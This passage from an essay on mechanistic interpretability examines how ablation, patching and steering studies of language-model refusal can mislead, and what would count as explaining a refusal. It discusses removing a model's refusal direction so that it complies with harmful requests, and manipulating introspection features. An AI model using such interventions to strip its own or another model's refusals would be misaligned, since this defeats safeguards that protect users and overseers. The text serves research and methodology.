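Finding a component that suppresses a report shows what the model would be more likely to say without that component. Whether the report is true depends on what produces it. For example, L10H7 in GPT-2 Small often suppresses a word that would be wrong.

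Macar and colleagues ran Gemma without injecting a thought, but set the gate features to the values they take when one is injected. Gemma then falsely claimed to detect a thought on up to 25.1% of trials. The change had weakened the model's default denial without adding anything for it to detect.

How far to trust a report also depends on how common the reported state is. With the refusal direction removed and injections on half the trials, about 90% of Gemma's claims of an injection would be correct. If only one trial in a hundred had an injection, about 8% would be correct at the same detection and false-alarm rates.

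Nobody can do this calculation for claims of consciousness, because it requires some trials on which the model is known to have experience and others on which it is known to lack it, and no such trials exist. Berg and colleagues don't claim to have shown that Llama is conscious. They say the best evidence would come from activations showing that the focusing prompt causes the kinds of processing that theories of consciousness describe. Steering the deception features can't provide that evidence, because it changes which answer the model gives without showing what the answer is based on.

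## How an ablation or patching test can mislead

Most of the evidence about refusal components comes from changing a model's activations and checking whether its replies change. Such a test can succeed for the wrong reason. The change may affect the reply through a path the model doesn't normally use, or it may damage the model so badly that it can't refuse anything. Even when the test works as intended, its result may fit several incompatible circuits equally well.

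### A path that is normally dormant

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how patching along a direction can create a causal path instead of finding one. Their simplest example is a network with one input x, three hidden units and one output y:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The output always equals the input x, and only h₃ carries x to the output. The first unit, h₁, also stores x but has no connection to the output. The second, h₂, has a strong connection to the output but is dormant because its value is always 0.

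Suppose a researcher patches from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1. Patching h₃ changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 5), and the output becomes 5. Patching h₁ alone or h₂ alone leaves the output at 1.

The researcher can also patch along v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), the direction halfway between the first two units. The coordinates of the two runs along v are 1/√2 and 5/√2, so the patch adds 4/√2 times v, which is (2, 2, 0). The hidden units become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the researcher had patched h₃. The runs differ along v because of h₁, but the patch changes the output through h₂, which is 0 in every ordinary run.

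Ablation fails in the same way. With x = 5, removing the coordinate along v changes the hidden units from (5, 0, 5) to (2.5, −2.5, 5), and the output falls to 0. So v passes tests of both necessity and sufficiency, even though a complete description of the network needs to mention only h₃.

Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find a similar direction in GPT-2 Small, with the sentences about John and Mary. DAS searches by gradient descent for a direction along which patching changes the output as intended. The patches came from sentences that introduce the two names in the opposite order, so they should make the model prefer the wrong name. The table shows what percentage of the logit difference between the right and wrong names each patch removed. Above 100%, the model prefers the wrong name on average.

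| What the researchers patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of it that later computation reads | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Only the part that later computation ignores | 0% | 13.9% |

The MLP has 3,072 hidden units but writes to a residual stream with 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activity don't affect its output. For the residual stream, the researchers counted a part as read if it affects the queries of the three heads that copy the name.

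Patching one direction in the MLP's activation has a large effect, but patching the whole activation, which includes that direction, slightly strengthens the right answer. Most of the effect also disappears when the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights map to zero is removed. Neither happens in the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, so finding such a direction is weak evidence of what the MLP has learned.

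### Whether the effect is an illusion

Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that inputs make activations vary in many directions, including some that later components ignore, and that a faithful representation can overlap with those directions.

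They also argue that the toy network has more than one valid description. Patching along (1/√2, −1/√2, 0) changes the output by the same amount as patching along v, but in the opposite direction, so the network can be described as computing x − x + x, with two copies that cancel. Makelov and colleagues accept that cancelling paths are possible but consider them an unlikely explanation in real models, since their analysis predicts such a pair in nearly every MLP that lies between two communicating components.

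Wu and colleagues apply the check for unread parts to h₃, which both teams consider faithful. The part of h₃ that the output reads is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along it gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, or 20% of the intended change, so the check would reject the right answer. But this result depends on leaving the vector at its length of about 0.45. Rescaling it to length 1 restores the full effect, although Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make the loss larger. Likewise, v keeps 40% of its effect without rescaling and all of it with rescaling. The check can't tell the two directions apart in this network because the output reads only one direction. It is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP writes to hundreds of dimensions.

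The two teams agree on most of the facts. When Wu and colleagues repeated the GPT-2 experiment, they too found very little information about the order of the names in the MLP and a good deal in the residual stream. But the teams disagree about what a successful patch explains. A researcher can use a direction like v to control the output, but can't rely on it to learn how the model ordinarily produces that output.

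A newer result makes the second goal harder to reach. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream because everything at a token position has to pass through it. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar error that doesn't need a dormant direction. A search can combine a direction that distinguishes inputs with an unrelated direction that steers outputs, even if both are active in ordinary runs. For example, it could link the gender of a sentence's subject to the direction for plural verbs, so that a patch from "woman" to "man" would change "is" to "are". The paper reports that DAS finds such combinations in grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks when it uses linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

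The same could happen with refusal. Suppose that at an early layer, a harmful request about chemistry has a topic coordinate of 1 and a harmless request about cooking has −1. Both have a refusal coordinate of −0.5, because the model hasn't detected the harm yet, and the model will refuse if later layers receive a refusal coordinate above 0. Patching from the chemistry request into the cooking one, along the direction halfway between the topic and refusal directions, adds 1 to each coordinate. The refusal coordinate rises to 0.5 and the model refuses. The result looks right because the model also refuses the chemistry request without patching, but the topic may play no part in that refusal.

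Patching each direction separately would reveal this error, because neither has an effect alone. Patching the whole activation is a useful second check. These checks matter most for directions that researchers found by optimising their effect on refusal, as Wollschläger and colleagues did. Directions computed as a difference of means are less prone to this error.

### A model too damaged to refuse

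An intervention can lower the refusal rate by destroying a model's ability to understand requests or write coherent replies, as one of the ablations did in GPT-OSS. A scoring method that only checks for stock refusal phrases counts incoherent output as compliance, so someone has to read a sample of the replies or have a judge model score their coherence separately.

An altered model can write fluently about the wrong request, as Gemma seemed to do when it listed table parts after Tan's patch, so coherent output doesn't show that the model understood the request. Researchers can check by asking the altered model what the user requested and whether the request could cause harm. If it answers correctly but no longer refuses, the intervention has probably affected a step after the model recognises that a request is harmful.

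The altered model should also behave as before on benign prompts. Scores on general tests are a fairly coarse measure of this, since a model can keep its score in school mathematics while its replies to other questions change. Harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones in subject and wording are a better test. It also helps to include questions whose correct answer begins with "No" or "I", because an intervention that only makes those openings less likely would reduce the first-token refusal score even though its effect isn't specific to refusal.

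A third check is to test random components too, as in the Qwen2.5-7B experiments, where random sets of edges had little effect. But intervening on a random component of the same size may disturb the model much less. In a residual stream with 3,584 dimensions, an activation's coordinate along a random direction is typically about 1/√3,584, or 1.7%, of the activation's length. If an activation has length 100 and its coordinate along the refusal direction is 40, ablating the refusal direction removes 40, while ablating a random direction removes about 1.7. A fairer control would change the activation by 40 in a random direction, or ablate a direction that separates two harmless topics and has an equally large coordinate.

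Damage from an ablation makes a component look more important to refusal than it is. Self-repair can make it look less important, so an ablation that leaves refusals unchanged doesn't prove that the component plays no part in them.

### The contrast, the corruption and the metric

In a second experiment, Makelov and colleagues found directions that make a larger GPT-2 model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". They trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only return the answer from the other prompt. That would work for any pair of facts and would not show how the model recalls them.

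Refusal experiments face the same problem. At some point before the first word of the reply, the activations encode that the model is about to refuse. Copying them into another run will produce a refusal, whatever caused the original one. To claim that a component responds to harm, researchers therefore have to use more than one contrast, as Joad and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues did. The test prompts should also differ from the training prompts in subject and template. Makelov and colleagues tested on new names, objects, places and templates in their experiment with names.

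The corruption, meaning whatever replaces the original activation, can determine the result by itself. Suppose that an attention head adds 5 to the refusal coordinate on every harmful prompt and 1 on every harmless prompt:

| Replacement for the head's output on a harmful prompt | Value | Drop in the refusal coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 5 |
| Average over harmless prompts | 1 | 4 |
| Average over an equal mix of both | 3 | 2 |
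| Average over harmful prompts | 5 | 0 |

All four are reasonable forms of ablation, but they measure different things. The last would make the head look irrelevant because it only tests whether differences among harmful prompts matter. For a claim about why the model refuses a harmful request but answers a similar harmless one, the average over harmless prompts is a better comparison, and the value from a matched harmless prompt is better still.

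The dispute over GPT-2 is also about which metric to use. Intervening on the direction in the MLP removed 46.7% of the logit difference, but the model switched to the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the direction in the residual stream. Wu and colleagues treat 4.2% as a failure to find anything. They point out that lowering the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 would remove about half of the logit difference without changing the model's choice. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to the same signal, so one that accounts for half of the difference matters even if it can't change the answer alone.

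If ablating a component lowers the log-odds of refusing from 6 to 3, the component accounts for half of the log-odds, but the probability of a refusal falls only from 99.8% to 95.3%. If three components each contribute 3, ablating all of them lowers the log-odds to −3 and the probability to 4.7%. Reporting both the log-odds and the refusal rate lets readers tell whether a component that has little effect on behaviour also contributes little to the log-odds.

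### Several circuits that fit equally well

More than one circuit can pass every test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the circuits that passed in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each, which they trained to compute XOR. XOR outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute this, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

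The researchers first ran every subnetwork alone and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to interpret its units as logic gates that fit the activations, and found an average of 535.8. They also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that responded to interventions exactly as each algorithm predicted. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, with 159 mappings in total.

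The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Training a network on more logic gates at once lowered the number, up to about four gates, possibly because the network then had less spare capacity. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These counts probably exaggerate how much the explanations disagree, because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations. Two circuits that differ by one redundant unit would count separately. But two different algorithms found in one network do conflict. It is also unclear how far the result extends to language models, which are much larger but learn many more tasks. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and argue that anyone who expects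 the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

One reply is that an explanation of a model's behaviour needn't be unique if it predicts and controls that behaviour. This is a reasonable defence of the claim that a circuit is enough to produce refusals, but it doesn't justify calling that circuit *the* refusal circuit. To make the stronger claim, researchers would have to repeat the search with different prompts and starting points, measure how far the resulting circuits overlap, and find prompts for which those circuits predict different behaviour.

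### An algorithm that fits any network

The algorithm-first search relies on causal abstraction, which holds that a network implements an algorithm if changing a variable in the algorithm and making the corresponding change in the network always lead to the same output. An alignment map specifies which changes correspond. Researchers measure the fit by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps between runs after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts.

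Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this criterion becomes trivial if the map can be any reversible function. Any algorithm that solves a task then fits any network that solves it, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input.
- Some activation at every layer can produce each possible output.
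- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Because the activations identify the input, a flexible enough map can look up what the algorithm would output after a swap and select activations that produce that output. The map then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. An account of refusal with absurd intermediate steps could therefore pass the test, as long as it predicted refusal for the right requests.

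The experiments go further than the theorem because they include networks that can't do the task. Sutter and colleagues used nonlinear maps to align a simple algorithm for the task with two names to Pythia language models whose weights were still random, and the accuracy reached 100%. With linear maps, accuracy followed the model's own performance much more closely during training and came close to perfect only once the model had learned the task.

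Restricting the map to linear functions is therefore one answer to the problem. The restriction may exclude few real causal variables, since *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of one with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. But a researcher who assumes linearity can't use the result to show that the model represents things linearly. The restriction also doesn't fully solve the problem, because the combinations in *Parasite Features* pass with linear maps.

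Researchers can also test the map on new material. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the flexible map no longer worked well. Their theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn one that generalises. Most studies of refusal use single directions or ordinary patching, so the theorem doesn't directly undermine them. It would matter if researchers started training flexible maps to find a variable such as "the request is harmful".

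### Whether a feature matches its label

Labels such as "harm detection" and "can't answer" describe the text that activates a feature, not how the feature affects the output, so researchers often steer with the feature to see whether the replies fit the label.

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to reproduce Anthropic's claims, from research on Claude 3 Sonnet, that sparse autoencoders find interpretable features and that these features can steer a model. They couldn't examine Claude directly, so they used publicly available autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B. Under their working definition, a feature for a concept must be active when the concept appears in the input, and manipulating the feature must change the concept's role in the output.

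The researchers reproduced basic examples of both claims, but steering was fragile and depended on the layer, strength and context. Some features activated in unexpected ways, and features with similar themes were hard to tell apart. The researchers conclude that current methods often aren't reliable enough for safety-critical uses.

The paper describes this as an initial stress test, and it covers one fairly small model. Its relevance to Claude depends on different models learning similar features. Still, it shows why a few successful examples of steering are weak evidence for a feature's label. If a researcher tries several layers and steering strengths until the replies match the label, the match is partly a result of the search. Researchers should also test a feature labelled "harmful request" on harmless text with similar words, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer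 program, and on harmful requests that avoid those words.

### What a report on a refusal circuit should contain

- The exact behaviour and scoring method, with sample replies and a check of the scores by hand.
- Both the refusal rate and the log-odds, with their uncertainty.
- The activations that replaced the originals, and results with at least one other replacement, preferably from matched harmless requests.
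- For a direction found by optimisation, the effects of patching its parts separately and of patching the whole activation.
- The altered model's coherence, its replies to similar harmless requests, and whether it still recognises what the user wants.
- Random controls that disturb the activations by the same amount.
- Results on subjects, wordings and templates that played no part in the search.
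- The overlap between circuits from repeated searches, and any prompts on which their predictions differ.
- Every layer and steering strength the researchers tried, including those that didn't work.

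## When a located component explains a refusal

Suppose a component passes all these checks and really does cause a model to refuse. Whether it explains the refusal depends partly on what the person asking wants to know. Someone who asks why an assistant declined to help break into a building could mean any of these:

- Why did it refuse this request, when it would help a tenant who is locked out?
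- Why did it refuse in these words, with an apology and a remark about the law?
- Why does it refuse requests at all, when the base model it came from does not reliably do so?

### One component and three questions

In philosophy, a contrastive explanation is an account of why one thing happened rather than another. Suppose the coordinate along the refusal direction is higher for the burglary request than for the tenant's request, and the model answers the burglary request when a researcher lowers its coordinate to the value for the tenant's request. The coordinate then explains why the model refused the burglary request and answered the tenant's, because it differs between the two requests and that difference changes the reply.

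The coordinate doesn't explain how a refusal is worded. Khindkar and Povarova could change the wording of Gemma's refusals without changing most of its decisions, so something besides the decision to refuse must influence the words. The coordinate also doesn't explain why the model refuses at all. That depends on how later layers came to produce a refusal when the coordinate's value is high.

Some differences between replies also need another explanation. With the refusal direction removed, Llama 2 70B still complied with far fewer harmful requests when it had its default system prompt than when it had none. Because the direction was removed in both cases, it can't explain the difference.

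Some refusals have no explanation inside the network. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of refusing a borderline request, and it refuses on Monday but answers the identical request on Tuesday. The activations from which it began its reply were the same on both days, but the system drew a different token. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) separates the model, which only returns probabilities for the next token, from the system around it, which includes the sampling method and any tools. Mechanistic interpretability explains the model, so it can explain why the chance of refusing was 60%, but not why Monday's draw was a refusal.

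### Explanations from training

People usually explain why a model refuses at all by saying that its developers wanted it to avoid causing harm. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would call this a telic explanation, one that cites a purpose, like saying that the heart exists to pump blood. It is true but incomplete. To explain how the purpose became a behaviour, we need to know what training changed.

*Explanation in an Emerging Science of Large Language Models*, a 2026 ICML paper, treats analyses of training as a form of explanation, alongside mechanistic interpretability and statistical learning theory. It classifies explanations by level of organisation, mode of analysis, temporal scope and scope of generalisation. Explanations of how activations produce one reply and of how training produced the weights presumably differ most in temporal scope. Trott's *How a model got its weights* also argues for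 studying how models develop during training.

Macar and colleagues' experiment with OLMo is a good example of explaining an ability by how a model was trained. The model learned to detect injected thoughts in one stage of post-training, but hardly at all when the preferred answers were random. This helps explain why the trained model has the ability, without referring to any component. But it doesn't explain why the model detects one concept and misses another.

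Studying a model during training can also change how researchers interpret a component they have already found. A finished Pythia model contains both heads that copy repeated names and a head that suppresses them, but Dahiya and Blondin needed the versions saved during training to see that the copying came first.

### What a cause leaves out

The tests of control in earlier experiments rest on an interventionist view of causation. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes X as a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probability of Y, while everything else in the system stays fixed. Ablating a direction at every layer doesn't hold everything else fixed, because later components respond to the change. It can therefore show that the direction is a cause of refusal, but not that it is a direct cause.

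A mechanistic explanation has to identify the parts that produce a behaviour, what each part does, and how they interact, so finding a cause isn't enough. For example, cutting a car's fuel line stops the car, which is good evidence that it needs fuel to run, but this doesn't show how the engine turns fuel into motion.

The causal and mechanistic views of explanation are fairly compatible, since researchers use interventions to discover mechanisms, but the views differ on when an explanation is complete. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) favour mechanistic explanation but note that some philosophers of neuroscience and psychology accept causal explanations that describe no mechanism. They add that much of this dispute depends on how broadly one defines a mechanism.

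On both views, redescribing a behaviour does not explain it. Saying that a model refused because "I" had the highest logit only restates in technical terms how the refusal began. Millière and Buckner call this the re-description fallacy, and their examples include explaining a language model's behaviour by saying that it predicts the next token or multiplies matrices.

A statistical model can predict refusals well without explaining them. Suppose a spreadsheet predicts 95% of a chatbot's refusals from the words in each request. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) describes the philosopher Carl Craver's distinction between phenomenal models, like the spreadsheet, and explanatory models, which describe what produces the behaviour. Craver and Kaplan proposed that a model has explanatory force only if at least some of its variables and dependencies correspond to real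 components and causal relations in the system.

Because the condition requires only some correspondence with the network, an explanatory model can meet it to different degrees. A model with the rule "refuse if the coordinate is above 5" has one variable that corresponds to something in the network. If researchers also found the components that raise the coordinate and those that respond to it, more of the model would correspond to the network, and the model would explain more.

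### From parts to a working whole

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that separate findings about a trained system do not add up to an understanding of how it works as a whole. They criticise the practice in explainable AI of choosing a different method for each context, such as highlighting the inputs that most influenced a decision. They defend circuit research and treat localisation (assigning a function to a particular part) as one of several steps it needs.

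One example is CLIP, an image model that classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a label with the word "phone" on it. Highlighting the label would show which part of the image mattered, but not why CLIP relied on the writing instead of the fruit. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond to both images and text. This finding explains the mistake and suggests that other written labels will also mislead the model.

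Kästner and Crook's main example is a circuit for detecting curves in InceptionV1, an older image classifier. The circuit covers five early layers and about 50,000 parameters, but its discoverers could describe in a few sentences how simple edge filters build lines and lines build curves. One of them then followed that description to set the weights of a new network by hand, and the new network's responses to test images closely matched those of the original. Kästner and Crook call this step recomposition and consider it a severe test, meaning that a false description would very probably have failed it.

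Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu's test of a refusal circuit in Qwen2.5 looks similar but is less demanding, because every component kept its trained weights. The circuit could therefore produce refusals even if nobody understood what its parts compute. McDougall and colleagues came closer to recomposition when they reduced a GPT-2 head to the operation they had described, although their main test still used the head's real attention weights.

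Rebuilding a small group of heads by hand seems a fair test of a claim about how those heads turn a harm signal into a refusal signal. It would be unreasonable to demand the same for everything that happens when a chatbot refuses. Kästner and Crook accept that researchers needn't explain a model down to its parameters, and that a fairly abstract description is sometimes enough.

### Why a complete trace explains little

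Ayonrinde and Jaburi define a valid explanation in mechanistic interpretability by four conditions. It must concern the model rather than the surrounding system, refer to real entities in the model, give a causal chain without unexplained gaps, and make predictions that could turn out false.

The full record of a network's computation is a complete account of its reply. A network with 2 billion parameters performs roughly 2 billion multiplications per token, so the record for a 20-token prompt would contain about 40 billion. Reading one per second would take well over a thousand years. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that such a record proves that the network gives this output for this input, but is usually a poor explanation because it is neither concise nor illuminating.

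Besides being long, the trace doesn't show which steps made the model refuse rather than answer. A second trace, from a similar request that the model answered, would differ from it in almost every number. And because the trace covers only one prompt, it doesn't show what two refusals have in common.

A useful account therefore has to leave out detail while still matching what the model does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest calling an account faithful to the extent that the activations it gives for each layer match the model's own, so matching the final output is not enough. This standard is stricter than the faithfulness score for the reconstruction circuit in Qwen2.5, which measures only one coordinate at one layer.

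How much detail to leave out depends on the level of description. Tan's study of Gemma describes refusal as three stages, but each stage contains heads and MLPs, and each head contains matrices. According to Williams and colleagues, mechanisms are often nested in this way, so one simple activity at one level can be a whole mechanism at the level below. They consider no level more truly mechanistic than the others. They would judge a decomposition of a network by how well it helps researchers understand causes, predict behaviour and intervene, and they reject the idea that only one decomposition is correct.

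This pluralism makes sense when the explanations are at different levels, since one computation can be accurately described both as three stages and as several dozen heads. It doesn't help when two explanations at the same level contradict each other, for instance if a single head starts every refusal in one and no head does in the other. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) mentions one such conflict, in which two studies of the same algorithmic task proposed inconsistent mechanisms for the same model, although both explanations appeared valid.

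Ayonrinde and Jaburi are less pluralist than Williams and colleagues about what there is to find. They argue that a network has one ideal explanation in terms of its learned structure, although the most useful version depends on who wants it and why. They say it would be a remarkable coincidence if an account correctly predicted the activations at every layer and the results of interventions but was badly wrong. However, Méloux and colleagues studied small networks in which two different algorithms passed the same intervention tests perfectly. This is a reason for caution, but it doesn't refute the argument, because those tests didn't require an account of every layer's activations.

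### What a light switch explains

"Someone turned off the light" can be a good explanation of why a room is dark, even without a theory of electricity. The theory wouldn't help explain why this room is dark and the next one is lit, because electricity works the same way in both.

One could likewise argue that if a model refuses when its coordinate along the refusal direction is high and answers when it is low, the coordinate explains the difference, even if nobody knows how the rest of the network works. Kelly, in *Compression Dynamics Control*, proposes that such directions are best understood as control signals that redirect the model's inference before it reaches an output. If that is right, the comparison with a switch is quite close.

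Modest knowledge of this kind can be very useful. Jang notes in *Why AI research needs the philosophy of science* that people had steam engines before thermodynamics and vaccines before germ theory. Ayonrinde and Jaburi likewise accept that a rough explanation may be enough for a crude intervention, but a guarantee about a model's behaviour needs a much more precise one.

Knowing that a coordinate controls refusal isn't enough to predict which requests a model will refuse. That also requires knowing what sets the coordinate. Whatever sets it is part of the same network whose behaviour we want to explain, so the explanation should include it. An explanation that stops at the coordinate leaves out how the model distinguishes harmful requests from legitimate ones, which is probably what most people want to know when they ask why it refused.

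Angelou (2025), in *Three levels for large language model cognition*, worries that locating concepts in a model by pointing to directions doesn't explain how or why anything happens. This criticism is fair when researchers have only located a direction, but too harsh once an intervention has shown that the direction makes a difference, because that result answers one kind of why-question.

A researcher can measure the coordinate on any new prompt and use it to predict whether the model will refuse, which could be useful for monitoring. But the model has to process the prompt up to that layer first, and by then it may already have done most of the processing needed to recognise the harm. Predicting the refusal from the request itself requires some account of what raises the coordinate.

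### Fitting old cases and predicting new ones

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish an explanation's accuracy, the probability it assigns to the data researchers had when they devised it, from its fruitfulness, the probability it assigns to data they obtain later. Suppose an account of refusal assigns a probability of 0.9 to what the model did on each of ten known prompts. If it treats the prompts as independent, its accuracy is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. On ten new prompts it assigns only 0.5 to each outcome, so its fruitfulness is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. Tossing a coin would predict the new outcomes equally well, so the account fits the old prompts but captures nothing that generalises.

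They also prefer explanations that are hard to vary, an idea from the physicist David Deutsch. They score an explanation E as

log(accuracy of E) − complexity of E,

and call it hard to vary if every small change lowers the score. For example, an added exception might raise the log accuracy by 2 bits because it fits one more odd reply. If stating the exception adds 10 bits of complexity, the score falls by 8.

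On its own, the claim that a model has a harm detector can be made to fit any reply. If the model answers a harmful request, someone can say that the detector missed it, and if the model refuses a harmless one, that the detector misfired. The claim becomes testable if researchers measure the detector separately from the refusal, as Zhao and colleagues tried to do with their harm score. They could then tell whether a model that answered a harmful request had detected the harm or missed it.

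### Four tests

The table compares four proposed explanations. A stated contrast is a pair of outcomes, such as refusing one request and answering another. Natural behaviour is what the model does when nobody changes its activations.

| Proposed explanation | Answers a stated contrast | Predicts unseen inputs | Says how the parts work | Covers natural behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal direction, in many chat models | Yes for an altered and an unaltered model, partly for two different requests | Predicts what removal will do to new requests, but not which requests the model will refuse | Only in part, and accounts differ between models | Partly, since some refusals do not depend on it |
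| Default refusal for unfamiliar names, in Claude 3.5 Haiku | Yes, for Batkin and Jordan | Makes a clear prediction about familiar names, which still needs a proper test | Largely, but the graphs take attention as given | For a few prompts |
| Copy suppression, in GPT-2 Small | Yes, for "love" and "war" | Yes, on web text and on true statements | Yes, though not how strongly the head attends | Yes, better for the direction of the effect than for its size |
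| Introspection gates, in Gemma 3 27B | Yes, for trials with and without an injection | Weakly for individual concepts | In outline, with a very large set of evidence carriers | Hardly, because the injection is artificial |

All four do fairly well on contrasts, because interventions are designed to compare two outcomes. But studies of the refusal direction often compare a model with the direction to the same model without it. Their evidence is therefore better for explaining why the altered model answered than why the ordinary model refuses one request and answers another.

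Copy suppression has the best record on prediction. It correctly predicted Campregher and colleagues' result on true statements, while a rival explanation predicted the wrong result. A test with names that range from invented to famous could provide similar support for the default refusal account.

The gates in Gemma show how an explanation can account for one contrast but little beyond it. They help explain why Gemma reports injected thoughts, but the activity of the highest-ranked gate poorly predicts which concepts the model will report. Users don't inject vectors, so the experiment doesn't establish what the gates do in an ordinary conversation. The text that activates the highest-ranked gate suggests that its normal role is much broader than denying injected thoughts.

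Copy suppression is also easier to explain than the behaviours in the other accounts, because it involves one head in a small model and a rule about tokens. Harmful requests cover many subjects, and people often disagree about which ones are harmful. An account of refusal could therefore do worse on these tests even if the research is just as good.

A prediction test for refusal also needs a good baseline. Suppose 95 of 100 new prompts are obviously harmful or obviously harmless, and the model responds to each as anyone would expect. A person who knows nothing about the model's circuits could predict those 95 replies correctly, so only the other 5 can show whether an account of the mechanism improves prediction. For example, a researcher might use the account to predict that the model will refuse a harmless question because its wording activates a feature for weapons. Researchers should write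 down such predictions before they run the model, and choose many more borderline prompts than a typical data set contains.

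## Whether the circuit only restates what it was meant to explain

An account of refusal could predict borderline cases well without explaining how the model tells harmful requests from harmless ones. Suppose researchers find a part of a model that is active on harmful requests and inactive on harmless ones, even in hard cases, and that ablating this part stops refusals. They can predict what the model will refuse by measuring the part's activity. But so far they can explain how the model distinguishes the two kinds of request only by saying that it contains a part that distinguishes them.

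### The regress in premises

The objection runs as follows:

1. The model refused because one of its parts recognised harm in the request and blocked the reply.
2. Recognising harm and blocking the reply is the ability that the explanation had to account for.
3. Premise 1 credits the part with this ability and doesn't say how the part exercises it.
4. An ability that needs explaining in the model needs explaining just as much in one of its parts.
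5. So the part needs the same explanation that the model did.
6. If the next explanation credits a still smaller part with the ability, steps 2 to 5 apply again.

Philosophers devised arguments of this kind for theories of the human mind, so applying one to refusal circuits extends it to a new subject. They call the inner part a homunculus, Latin for "little man". Nizami (2017), in *Reductionism ad absurdum*, notes that René Descartes warned against imagining a homunculus in the brain that sees images for us. If seeing requires a little man inside to look at a picture, he also has to see, and so needs another little man inside him.

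In a language model, the series of parts can't go on forever. If each part has half as many weights as the one before, a model with 2 billion weights is down to less than one weight after 31 steps. A single multiplication can't recognise harm, so at some point the ability to do so has to come from parts that lack it. The objection is therefore that an explanation has stopped too early, at a part that still has the whole ability.

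The term "refusal gate" would explain nothing if all we knew about the gate was that the model refuses when it is on. Molière mocked this kind of explanation in a play about doctors, in which a sleeping potion works because it has a "dormitive virtue", a power to cause sleep. Researchers who have located the gate know more than that. Like a chemist who has isolated the potion's active ingredient, they know what produces the effect but not yet how.

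### When an unanswered question is harmless

Every explanation that cites a cause leaves open what produced that cause. If a window broke because a ball hit it, we can still ask who threw the ball, and then why. These questions may never end, but the first answer is still informative, because the ball hitting the window is a different event from the window breaking.

Suppose the coordinate along the refusal direction was high because certain attention heads wrote along that direction. The heads did so because a feature for explosives was active at an earlier token, and that feature was active because the token was "bomb". Each step cites something different from what it explains, so the explanation would be informative even if we didn't know why training produced these connections. If we said instead that the coordinate was high because a harm detector detected harm, we would still have to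 explain how the detector does that, which is almost the question we started with.

A high harm signal can still help explain why a model refused one request and answered a similar one. The regress is a problem only for explanations of the model's general ability to sort requests into harmful and harmless.

### Freud's censor

The closest precedent for the objection is the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre's argument against Sigmund Freud in *Being and Nothingness* (1943). Freud thought that people repress unacceptable wishes, keeping them out of awareness, and he sometimes assigned this work to a censor inside the mind. Sartre objected that the censor must recognise the wishes to pick out which ones to repress. The person was supposed to be unaware of the wish, but now part of the person must know about it and somehow also not know.

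The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jean-Paul Sartre* says that Sartre accused Freud of pseudo-explanation, because he thought Freud had moved the problem to another level without solving it. The entry adds that people today might call this a homuncular fallacy, and that scholars disagree about whether Sartre was fair to Freud's work as a whole.

Sartre argues that anything that blocks some wishes and not others must respond to a difference between them. The same is true of a component that blocks replies to some requests and not others. Sartre also argues that the censor must be aware of what it represses, because "All knowing is consciousness of knowing". Du Plessis quotes this premise in *A Philosophical Analysis of Sartre's Critique of Freud's Depth-psychological Account of Self-Deception* and rejects it, citing psychological research on thoughts and motives outside awareness.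 The premise matters little for language models anyway, because a component can respond to a difference between requests without being aware of it, as a smoke alarm responds to smoke.

Rejecting the premise doesn't answer the rest of the objection. *Expression and the Unconscious* interprets Sartre's argument as mainly conceptual. On this reading, saying that the unconscious deceives a person restates facts about that person's actions and intentions as facts about a part of them. *Not to Know What One Knows* similarly describes Sartre as trying to show that Freud only moves the paradox to the censor. Even an unconscious censor has to recognise forbidden wishes, and we still don't know how it does so.

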